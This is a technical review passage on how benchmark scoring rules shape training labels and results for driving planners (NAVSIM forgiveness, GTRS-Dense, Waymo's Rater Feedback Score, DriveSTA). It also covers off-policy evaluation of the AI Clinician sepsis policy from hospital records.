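*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers use NAVSIM's scoring rules to train a planner as well as to grade it. Its main case is GTRS-Dense, a planner that chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 candidate paths. The planner's neural network predicts how each candidate would do on each check, and the planner uses these predictions to pick one. To train the network, the developers ran the checks on every candidate in every training scene and stored the results as labels.

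Their label generator includes the forgiveness rule. Forgiving a check changes at most one result in a scene when NAVSIM grades a planner, but in the label generator it marks all 16,384 candidates as passing that check.

Guo and colleagues reran the generator with forgiveness switched off and compared the output with the published labels. In 12,576 of the 103,288 training scenes (12.2%), the human driver scored zero on at least one check that the training loss uses. In 1,339 of those scenes, every candidate also failed the forgiven checks, so forgiveness hid no difference between candidates. In the other 11,237 (10.9% of all training scenes), some candidates passed a forgiven check and others failed it, but the published labels don't show which candidates passed.

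Lane keeping accounts for 9,982 of the 13,042 forgiven checks, or 77%. Another 2,156 involve traffic lights and 876 driving direction, while collisions and time to collision together account for only 28. Version 1's filter probably explains much of this pattern, since it screened for collisions but not for lane keeping or red lights. But the filter missed some low-scoring scenes. Guo and colleagues found 34 in the training set where the human scored below 0.8 even on the most lenient reading of the version 1 formula.

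When the generator forgave lane keeping, it usually changed most of the labels for that check from "fail" to "pass". In the median case, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates had failed. Few of them resembled the human's driving. Among the relabelled candidates in scenes with mixed results, the median greatest distance from the lane centre was 6.1 m, compared with 1.4 m for the human drivers. Only 9% of these candidates stayed within half a metre of the human's path. The damage is smaller than these figures suggest, because about two-thirds of the candidates also left the drivable area, and forgiveness never changed the labels for that check.

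### What the labels did to trained planners

Guo and colleagues next tested how well GTRS-Dense could tell good lane keeping from bad. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen passing candidate a higher lane-keeping score than a randomly chosen failing one. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

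The median AUC was 0.71 on test scenes in which the human had failed lane keeping and 0.98 on other test scenes with a similar number of failing candidates. Hydra-MDP, another planner whose published configuration uses the same labels, had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.98.

Guo and colleagues tested whether scenes in which people leave their lane are harder to judge in general by looking at the same network's predictions about the drivable area, whose labels forgiveness had not changed. The network was worse at lane keeping than at the drivable area, and by a much wider margin in the forgiven scenes than in the matched ones (a difference of 0.24). General difficulty therefore doesn't explain the gap, though lane keeping itself could still be harder to judge where the human left the lane.

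A retraining experiment gives more direct evidence. Guo and colleagues took the released GTRS-Dense network and trained it for another 300 steps on one of three sets of labels. The published labels include forgiveness. The masked labels leave each forgiven check out of the loss for that scene. The restored labels contain the results from before forgiveness. They repeated each run with three random seeds and tested the planners on 12,146 scenes. The averages over the three seeds were:

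| Labels used for retraining | AUC, forgiven scenes | Lane keeping (LK) | Agreement between plans (EC) | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.715 | 86.1 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Masked | 0.727 | 86.4 | 78.6 | 86.4 |
| Restored | 0.833 | 87.0 | 76.6 | 86.2 |

The lane-keeping and EPDMS columns give scores with forgiveness switched off.

Restoring the labels raised the AUC by 0.11 to 0.13 in every seed, but not to the level for matched scenes. In the 1,816 test scenes where the human had failed a check, the planner's lane-keeping score rose by 2.5 to 3.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 points elsewhere. The score for agreement between successive plans fell by 6.3 to 7.6 points in those scenes and by 0.8 to 2.1 points elsewhere. Guo and colleagues do not establish why agreement fell. It also fell in scenes where the lane-keeping result stayed the same, so the drop was not limited to plans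 that the new labels had brought back into the lane.

The overall score, EPDMS, showed no clear difference between the restored labels and the published ones. The difference was −0.25, −0.21 and +0.10 points in the three seeds, and every confidence interval included zero. This is unsurprising because lane keeping and agreement between plans each have a weight of only 2/16 in the formula. The gain of 0.9 points on one and the loss of 2.3 on the other would together lower the total by about 0.2 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

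Some of the human drivers had good reasons to leave the lane, so better lane keeping in these scenes is not necessarily better driving. The experiment shows that forgiveness in the labels affects a planner's behaviour, but it cannot show that the effect is harmful, because it measures improvement with the same check that forgiveness was meant to correct. The network had also learned from forgiven labels before the experiment began, and 300 steps may not undo all of that. Results after 530 steps were similar, but nobody has compared planners trained on the different labels from the start.

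### Dropping, forgiving and abstaining

Version 1's filter, version 2's waived penalties and the masked labels all deal with cases where the human driver failed a check, but each is based on a different assumption about why the driver failed.

Dropping the scene assumes that the failure makes the whole scene unusable, because the annotations are wrong or no good path exists. If only one check was at fault, the benchmark also loses the results of the other checks. It may lose hard scenes in particular, since people make mistakes in them.

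Forgiving the fault assumes that the human had a good reason or the annotation was wrong, and that the same explanation excuses whatever the planner did under that check.

Abstaining means leaving the check out for that scene and keeping the other checks. This requires assuming only that the check is unreliable there, without judging whether the human or the planner drove well.

For grading, forgiving and abstaining give almost the same result. Leaving out a multiplied term is the same as setting it to 1. In the worked example, leaving out lane keeping changes the divisor from 16 to 14, so the lane-keeper scores 13/14 = 0.93 and the drifter scores 13.5/14 = 0.96. Both scores are slightly lower than with forgiveness, but the drifter still scores higher.

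Forgiving a label and masking it differ more in training. A forgiven label trains the network to predict that every candidate keeps its lane, even one that crosses three lanes. With a masked label, the network learns nothing about lane keeping from that scene. In the retraining experiment, masking raised the lane-keeping score by 0.2 to 0.3 points over all test scenes, with no clear loss of agreement between plans. Restoring the labels produced a much larger gain, as one would expect if masking removes a misleading example without supplying a correct one.

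If the human was careless, none of the three is right and the check should stand. The log doesn't record the driver's reasons, so someone has to look for other evidence, as Cao and colleagues did when they went back to the video of the traffic light. It might also help to narrow forgiveness so that it excuses only planners that stay close to what the human did. In a test that suggests how much this would change, Guo and colleagues reran the lane-keeping check with the human's path in place of the lane centre, and 64% of the candidates that forgiveness had switched to "pass" failed again. They did not train a planner on such labels. The next section covers two methods that rely less on the recorded path. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score uses people's ratings of several trajectories, and DriveSTA searches for better trajectories.

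### A software fault that made almost every driver fail

All three responses assume that the human's result reflects how the human drove, but Wei, Yu and colleagues found a software setup in which it did not (*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, 2026).

Before NAVSIM simulates a path, it estimates the car's speed along it by solving a system of equations. With the library versions and processor that Wei and colleagues used, the standard solver could return absurd answers. In one test case, it gave a starting speed of −491 metres per second instead of about 12.5, which put the simulated car kilometres off the road. NAVSIM processes the human's path in the same way, so it wrongly marked the human as failing the checks for drivable area, driving direction or lane keeping in almost every scene. Under the forgiveness rule, every planner then passed the checks that the human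 had failed.

Wei and colleagues exposed the problem with two simple planners that receive no information about other road users. One drives straight ahead and the other follows the route. They compared these with the human's own path and with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that knows where everyone else is. They then rescored all four with a calculation that avoids the faulty step:

| Planner | EPDMS with the fault | EPDMS without the faulty step |
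|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, ignores traffic | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Follows the route, ignores traffic | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Human's recorded path | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

With the fault, a planner that ignores all other traffic outscored a human driver. The collision check did not prevent this, probably because a virtual car kilometres from the road rarely collides with anything.

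The solver triggered the failure. On 450 scenes, replacing only the solver put the straight-ahead planner back in last place with forgiveness still on. But forgiveness made the failure hard to notice. When Wei and colleagues switched forgiveness off and kept the faulty solver, the failure was obvious because the scores for the human, PDM-Closed and the straight-ahead planner all fell to almost zero.

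It is unclear how many published scores this affected, because papers rarely report the library versions involved. The fault does not explain the label study's results. Guo and colleagues checked the simulated human path in all 103,288 training scenes on their own machine, and none strayed more than 5.6 m from the recorded one. They did find that the label generator is sensitive to hardware. On a newer Intel processor with default settings, it did not reproduce the full set of published labels for any of the 4,992 scenes they tried.

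Wei and colleagues recommend that developers report their software versions, how often forgiveness turned a fail into a pass, and the score of a planner that ignores traffic. They do not recommend removing forgiveness, because strict scoring can give zero to the human driver and to PDM-Closed in scenes with a lot of interaction.

The forgiveness setting changes scores even when the software works. The released GTRS-Dense planner scores 90.0 with forgiveness and 86.6 without it, a difference of 3.5 points when calculated from the unrounded scores. That is larger than the gap between some recent planners on the same test set. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.9, and *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.1.

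### Do NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving?

In a closed-loop test, the planner keeps control of the car, so its earlier choices affect the situations it faces later. NAVSIM is a substitute that takes less compute, so its value depends on whether it ranks planners in a similar order to closed-loop tests.

The version 1 score, PDMS, tracks closed-loop driving performance fairly well. Dauner and colleagues compared it with closed-loop results for 151 planners in the nuPlan simulator, and it tracked them better than a score based on distance from the human's path. They caution that a high PDMS doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving, because small errors can build up over a longer drive.

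In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight planners with both a PDMS and a score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. SafeDrive, a notable exception, had the best results of the eight on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and came third on PDMS but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises. Progress predicted the closed-loop score better than collision avoidance did, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. However, all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, so the check barely distinguished them, and its lower correlation does not mean collisions are unimportant. The sample is also small, and a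 planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs.

Version 2 adds a second stage to bring the test closer to closed-loop testing. The planner must also plan from artificial camera views, rendered in advance, that place the car slightly off the human's course. The views nearest to where its first plan ended count most, and the final score multiplies the results of the two stages. This test is much harder, and Code WAM's score falls from 92.1 on the ordinary test set to 50.6 on navhard, the set that uses both stages. Planners can also change rank. DriveFuture is behind Code WAM on the ordinary set but ahead of it on navhard, with 55.5. Cao and colleagues discourage developers from reporting the EPDMS on the ordinary set.

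Across 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with closed-loop results in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. But Cao and colleagues had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and agreement between plans, because nuPlan doesn't support those checks in closed-loop tests. Traffic lights and lane keeping account for 93% of the forgiven checks in the training labels that Guo and colleagues examined. The correlation is therefore almost no evidence of whether forgiveness makes the score a better or worse guide to closed-loop driving.

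## Waymo's rated trajectories and searches for better ones

NAVSIM's forgiveness rule excuses a planner for a fault that the recorded driver also committed, but nobody judges whether the driver was right. For its own benchmark, the self-driving company Waymo had people rate several possible paths in each scene. DriveSTA, a planner from November 2026, automatically searches for paths that score higher than the recorded one and trains on them.

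### Why distance from the recorded path is a poor grade

The usual distance measure is the average displacement error (ADE). If pₜ is the planned position at time t and gₜ the recorded one, then over T time steps

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖pₜ − gₜ‖

Suppose a box lies in the road and the recorded driver passes 2 m to the left of it. One planner passes 2 m to the right, and another drives straight into the box. If these offsets held for the whole plan, the safe planner would have an error of 4 m from the recorded path, and the one that crashes would have an error of only 2 m. This matters less in ordinary traffic, where most good paths lie close together, than in an emergency, where there may be several very different safe paths.

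Rules like NAVSIM's have problems of their own in rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rules require annotated positions for every obstacle, which is impractical for a flock of birds. They also penalise leaving the road even when that is safest.

### How Waymo chose and rated the paths

Xu and colleagues released 4,021 20-second driving segments, each filmed by eight cameras. Some come from human driving and some from autonomous driving. The segments show rare events, such as debris on a freeway or a cyclist losing control. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, an automatic search picked out 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. The dataset has 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing, and Waymo keeps the test ratings hidden.

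Raters first watch the whole segment and choose its critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible. They are told to pick a frame where the car has already begun to respond, for instance by braking. Planners receive the car's motion over the four seconds leading up to that frame, which may hint at what the recorded driver decided.

A motion-prediction model then proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. A program groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and draws a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. The raters select three of these, including at least one they consider good. The score does not depend on the recorded path.

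Each of the three paths starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when a path has several faults. The best path in a scene must score at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

The basic deductions take few points off for a single serious fault. A collision counts as a safety fault, so a path whose only fault is a collision would get 8, the same as a safe path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. A path falls below 4 only if it has all three serious faults and a minor one, or receives an extra deduction. Raters probably penalize collisions more heavily than this, but the published rubric doesn't specify how many extra points to deduct.

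### The Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a plan with the three rated paths at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. For a path with rating s, the plan earns

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0), where d = max(Δlng / τlng, Δlat / τlat)

Here Δlng and Δlat are the plan's distances from the rated path along and across the direction of travel, and τlng and τlat are the tolerances:

| Time ahead | Tolerance across | Tolerance along |
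|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

These tolerances apply at starting speeds of 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more, and are half as large at walking pace. The rectangle within them is the path's trust region, where d is at most 1 and the plan gets the full rating. Outside it, the score falls tenfold each time d rises by 1. Xu and colleagues' version takes the best of the plan's three scores at each of the two moments, averages the two results, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

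If a path is rated 8 and a plan is 1.5 tolerances away from it at both moments, the plan scores 8 × 0.1^0.5, or about 2.5, which the floor raises to 4. The decay affects the score only in a narrow band just outside the tolerance. At 5 seconds and full speed, the score falls from 8 for a plan 1.8 m to the side of this path to 4 for one 2.34 m to the side.

The tolerance along the road is much looser. *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, Waymo's page for its 2025 challenge, attributes this to the difficulty of judging depth from cameras. A car that stops 7 m past the rated stopping point can still get the full rating, even if those 7 m include a pedestrian crossing.

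### Dangerous plans and unrated plans

Suppose the raters gave one path a 2 because it cuts off a cyclist. One planner matches that path, and another plans a path unlike any of the three they rated. Xu and colleagues' formula gives both plans a 4, so the score doesn't reflect the raters' objection to the first.

Waymo's challenge page gives a different rule, in which a plan takes the rating of the closest path and the floor applies only to plans outside the trust regions. The planner that cuts off the cyclist then gets 2 and the other gets 4, so a planner could gain two points by moving away from the dangerous path, wherever it ended up. *NTR* (2026) describes a third version, which also uses the closest path but applies the floor to every plan. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), whose planner topped the 2025 leaderboard, gives the score's range as 4 to 10, which fits a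 floor on every plan.

Under any of these versions, a plan far from all three rated paths scores 4, whether it would cause a crash or is a good option that the raters never considered. Two of Xu and colleagues' examples scored 4 this way. In one, the plan turned right where every rated path turned left. In the other, it drove fast through the space between a path that kept its lane and one that changed lanes.

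### What the evidence supports

Xu and colleagues first checked that changes expected to improve a planner also raise its score. On an internal test set, their baseline scored 7.14. Training on the new dataset raised this to 7.22, adding more cameras to 7.30, and sampling several plans per scene to 7.39. The scores rise in the expected order, but they span only 0.25 points, and the paper gives no margins of error.

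They also compared RFS with displacement error over 19 leaderboard submissions and found only a mild relation. A planner called WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors but a much lower RFS than most, and HMVLM showed the opposite pattern. The results show that the measures differ, but not that RFS is right. Waymo's leaderboard also measures displacement from the top-rated path instead of the recorded one, so the comparison provides little evidence about distance from the recorded path.

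The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), reports a better test. The researchers made a simulated car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted to it, then measured collisions, progress and departures from the road or route. RFS ranked the same path best as these measures did 82% of the time, compared with 51% for displacement error. This is good evidence for the raters' judgement, but it hardly tests the rest of the formula. Each rated path matches itself exactly, so the tolerances, decay and floor have little effect, whereas a planner's output is usually some distance from every rated path.

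RFS can also be used as a training reward. Rowe and colleagues first trained a planner to imitate recorded driving, then used reinforcement learning on 479 rated validation scenes. The planner produced eight plans per scene, and training favoured those with higher RFS. Its RFS on the hidden test rose from 7.91 to 7.99. Xu and colleagues contrast this with AutoVLA, which used displacement error as its reward and scored 7.56, but the two planners also differ in their training data and prompts. The before-and-after comparison is less confounded, and it shows a small gain on the same metric that the training optimised.

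Before that step, the planner scored 8.12 out of 10 on the validation set, and the recorded driving scored 8.13. The recorded driving may have lost points partly because some of it was poor and partly because some good paths fell outside the trust regions, but the average doesn't show how much each contributed.

A high score does not rule out danger either. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) presents plans that scored a perfect 10. In one scene, the recorded driver yields to a cyclist, but neither the plan nor the top-rated path does. In another, the plan heads for the edge of the road on a sharp bend. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

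Nobody has shown that planners with a higher RFS crash less on real roads. The benchmark grades a single five-second plan without testing how the planner responds to the results of following it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite the cost of realistic sensor simulation. An average over scenes can also hide a few disastrous plans, particularly because the scoring floor gives each of them 4 points.

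The best published result on the hidden test is 8.135, from Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). They took Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, and trained a small controller to adjust how strongly the reasoning affects the plan. The next best, DriveMA-4B, scored 8.079. If every scene counted equally, that lead would amount to about 21 of the 1,505 test scenes moving from the floor to a rating of 8. *NativeDrive* (2026) reports 7.86, the highest score in its comparison among methods that don't use reinforcement learning. The 8.13 for recorded driving comes from the validation set, so comparing it with 8.135 does not show that the leading planner outperforms the recorded drivers.

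### How DriveSTA finds alternatives to the human path

Human ratings are expensive, and Waymo has only three per scene. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) generate thousands of alternative trajectories per scene and grade them with NAVSIM's version 1 score.

Their planner, DriveSTA, learns from bent and stretched copies of the human's four-second path. The search picks an offset u for the end of the path and shifts each earlier position by part of it:

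new position = recorded position + b(r) × u, where b(r) = 6r⁵ − 15r⁴ + 10r³

The value r runs from 0 at the first sampled position to 1 at the last. With a 2 m offset to the left, the path starts where the human's did, is 1 m to the left of it at r = 0.5 and ends 2 m to the left. A forward offset makes the car cover more ground in the same time, so it drives faster.

A simulator drives each copy through the recorded traffic and scores it. The search tries at least 3,072 copies per scene and places three-quarters of them near offsets that have already scored well. Of the 317 million paths that Rao and colleagues kept, 49% scored a perfect 100 and 34% scored zero, so a small change to a good path can easily ruin it.

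To become a training target, a path must score at least 95 and get full marks for collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort and driving direction. It must also pass checks on whether a car could follow it and differ from the other targets by at least 25 cm on average. This left 2.61 million targets in 95,998 scenes. In the remaining 7,265 scenes, the planner imitates only the human path.

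DriveSTA proposes 64 paths for each scene, and training pulls different proposals toward different targets. The planner then picks a path by its predicted score, as in GTRS-Dense. In DriveSTA, a second network, the scorer, predicts that score. The scorer trains on failures as well as successes because it has to recognise bad paths without copying them.

With the scoring method fixed, adding the alternative targets raised the NAVSIM score from 93.78 to 94.42. The best of the 64 proposals averaged 99.78, so most of the remaining loss comes from choosing the wrong proposal. Giving the scorer extra stored paths, about an eighth of them complete failures, lowered the score from 94.53 to 94.42. Every version of the scorer also learned from the planner's own failed proposals, so this drop doesn't show that failures are useless. The differences are uncertain because Rao and colleagues trained each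 version once and reported its best result on the test set.

### What "better than the human" means here

Before screening, the search found a path that outscored the human's in 61.30% of scenes. But of the 45,413 human paths that scored below 95, 45,253 (99.6%) lost weighted points only on progress. These drivers covered less ground than NAVSIM's reference planner but rarely did anything the score counts as unsafe.

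For example, a driver who passes every check but makes 80% of the reference progress gets a score of (5 + 4 + 2) / 12, or about 92 out of 100. Stretching the path to full progress raises the score to 100 if the faster car still passes the checks, so a "better" path is usually a faster one.

Whether the faster path is really better depends on why the driver was slow. If the driver was dawdling on an empty road, the slowness isn't worth copying. But the driver may have slowed down in case a child at the kerb stepped out. If the child stayed there, the simulator replays that outcome, so the faster path passes every check and becomes a target. This is the same problem as the lucky gambles in the opening section. In a large log some children do step out, and the faster path fails in those scenes, but they are rare.

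The version 1 score ignores traffic lights, and Rao and colleagues list no separate check for them, so a target could run a red light. This seems to matter little in practice, since DriveSTA scored 99.7 for traffic lights on the ordinary version 2 test, although that figure includes forgiveness.

Several planners now outscore the human driver on NAVSIM version 1. *DriveZero* (2026), which trains on paths from a reinforcement-learning teacher instead of human paths, describes its larger version as the first end-to-end model to do so. The human scores below come from *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026), and the other scores come from Rao and colleagues. The "Scale" versions also trained on simulated scenes.

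| | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| DriveSTA | 99.2 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 95.1 |
| DriveSTA-Scale | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 93.4 | 95.6 |

All three planners do worse than the human on every safety check in the table but better on progress. Over 12,146 test scenes, a collision score of 99.2 equals about 97 scenes with a full at-fault collision. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the planners, because NAVSIM dropped scenes where the human scored badly, and the recorded traffic had reacted to the human's driving, not theirs. Even so, a higher total score here is poor evidence of safer driving.

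Closed-loop tests are more informative. In HUGSIM, a simulator that renders new camera views after every action, DriveSTA scored 44.0 on a measure that combines route completion with driving quality, ahead of DriveZero's 39.4. DriveSTA's collision score was only 69.2. Rao and colleagues did not use HUGSIM to test a version trained only on human paths, so it is unclear how much of DriveSTA's lead comes from the alternative targets.

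## Hospital records: judging a treatment policy that cannot be tried out

A developer who doubts a recorded driving manoeuvre can try a different one in a simulator, but if a patient received a large dose of a drug and died, nobody can find out what a smaller dose would have done for that patient. Trying an unproven policy on new patients could kill some of them, so researchers have tried to estimate from old records how well a new treatment policy would work.

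### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but differ widely in how much of each they give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, a policy learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital.

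They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, a clustering program used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to place the patient in one of 750 states. They sorted the doses of each of the two treatments into five levels, one for no dose and four for the quarters of the non-zero doses, which gives 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, then computed which action in each state had the highest expected reward.

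They tested the AI policy on data from 79,073 admissions at other US hospitals, where the only recorded outcome was death in hospital. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the AI recommended.

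A value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, since 8% mortality gives an average reward of 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 100 = 84. Actual mortality was 16.4%. Halving deaths would be extraordinary in a disease for which, as Komorowski and colleagues note, attempts to develop new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Whether the result is credible therefore depends largely on how they calculated the estimate.

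### Estimating one policy from another's records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the results of one policy from data collected under another. Here π_b is the doctors' policy, which produced the records, and π_e is the policy being evaluated.

Let H be one patient's history of states and actions, and R(H) its reward. The probability of that history under a policy π is

P_π(H) = p(s₀) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

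where Π means multiplying over all the steps. The p terms describe how ill the patient was on arrival and how the body responded to each treatment. The value of the new policy is the average reward over the histories it would produce. Multiplying and dividing by the probability under the doctors' policy gives

V(π_e) = Σ P_e(H) × R(H) = Σ P_b(H) × [P_e(H) / P_b(H)] × R(H)

The right-hand side is an average over histories that the doctors produce, with each reward multiplied by the ratio in brackets. The p terms are the same above and below the line, so they cancel, and nobody needs to know how the body responds to treatment. The ratio becomes a weight

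w(H) = Π π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

and the estimate from N patients is (1/N) × Σ wᵢRᵢ. This method is importance sampling. Its weights correct for how often doctors chose an action, unlike the quality weights on robot demonstrations, which reflect how skilled the operator was.

The estimate is right on average if doctors sometimes choose each action that the new policy would choose, and if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both their choice and the outcome.

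Even then, the estimate may rest on very few patients. Suppose the new policy always picks one action and doctors choose that action half the time. Each matching decision multiplies a patient's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and any mismatch makes it zero. After ten decisions, a patient whose doctors matched the policy every time has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Only about one patient in 1,024 has ten matches, so about 10 of 10,000 patients determine the whole estimate. If two of those ten died, the estimated mortality is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%.

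The basic formula can also produce impossible estimates. If 13 patients happened to match and all survived, the estimated survival rate would be 13 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 133%. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N, but introduces some bias in small samples.

### Few patients, and unusual ones

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the problem on sepsis patients from the same Boston database. The group, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained a policy designed much like the AI Clinician's and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a non-zero weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, against 13 for patients in general, because a short stay gives doctors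 fewer chances to disagree with the policy. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight.

To avoid discarding patients, Komorowski and colleagues had evaluated a version of the AI policy that took its preferred action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so that no patient's weight was exactly zero. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an agreement would, other things being equal. The result still depends mostly on patients whose recorded treatment matched the AI's preferred action at every step.

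These patients also tend to be less ill. Gottesman and colleagues found that one version of weighted importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above both the doctors and the learned policy. Only patients who received neither treatment count toward that policy's score, and most of them were at low risk to begin with.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed the same thing in the AI Clinician's published results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did in most of 500 versions of the model. They argued that the AI policy could benefit in a similar way. If it differs from the doctors on patients who are likely to die, those deaths barely lower its score but are fully counted in the doctors' score.

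Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug score is misleading for this reason, but that the AI policy is very different because it gives more vasopressors than the doctors do. This rules out that the AI policy scores well by withholding drugs, but it doesn't establish that the patients who dominate its score are typical. Checking that requires looking at who those patients are, and Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining how the weights are distributed.

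Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed too low for hours while the policy recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence, because their version used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that one patient in a different model is little proof. The four-hour steps are a better target for criticism. If a patient's pressure collapses and a doctor restores it with a vasopressor within the same step, the record may show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor. A policy could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse.

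### Sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often, so a treatment can look harmful when it helps. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose that 1,000 patients each face one decision, whether to receive a drug:

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 100 | 5 (5%) | 700 | 56 (8%) |
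| Severe illness | 180 | 72 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| All | 280 | 77 (27.5%) | 720 | 66 (9.2%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups, yet treated patients die three times as often overall.

Importance sampling corrects this if the record includes severity. Doctors treated 100 of the 800 mild patients, so each treated mild patient has a weight of 8. They treated 180 of the 200 severe patients, so each treated severe patient has a weight of 1.11. Among the treated, 5 mild and 72 severe patients died, so the estimated mortality if everyone received the drug is (8 × 5 + 1.11 × 72) / 1,000 = 12%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 16.4% if nobody received it.

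If the record omits severity, the doctors appear to treat every patient with a probability of 28%. All treated patients then get the same weight, the estimates stay at 27.5% and 9.2%, and a policy trained on them withholds a drug that works. Data from more patients would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them. The web form in the opening section had the same problem, because its log did not show whether the server was down.

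The missing fact may be something the doctor saw at the bedside, or something in the record that the developer lost when reducing it to a few hundred states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices, so the "best" treatment depended heavily on that arbitrary starting point. No statistical test can show that a record contains every relevant fact. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to ask experienced clinicians whether anything important is missing.

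The record may also omit doctors' aims. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment as futile, because those decisions were no longer meant to save the patient. The reason is sound, but they identified these patients partly by their deaths. If a patient had received vasopressors, the drugs had been stopped by the end of the data, and death followed within 24 hours, they counted this as withdrawal of treatment. This rule would also exclude a patient who died because a doctor stopped the drugs too early, which would make stopping look safer than it was.

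### Treatments that doctors rarely tried

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The log contained almost no evidence about leaving them untreated, and the algorithm rated this untried option above one with known bad results. Importance sampling helps little, because the log has hardly any patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendation and who could therefore be weighted.

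The AI Clinician's developers limited it to treatments that doctors had used reasonably often, and left out any transition between states that they had seen fewer than five times. Doctors had chosen the AI's recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. The limits help prevent wild recommendations, but a 5% match rate leaves very little data for evaluation. If doctors had a 5% chance of choosing the recommended action at each of three decisions, only one patient in 8,000 would have received it all three times.

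Gottesman and colleagues accept the limitation and recommend evaluating only policies that stay fairly close to what doctors do. Records can then help identify the best of the treatments already in use, but not a better one that nobody has tried.

### Is agreement with doctors a safer grade?

Because off-policy estimates are unreliable, some researchers also report how often a policy agrees with the recorded doctor. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports this agreement for a sepsis policy, along with measures of policy quality and safety, because the policy cannot be tested on patients.

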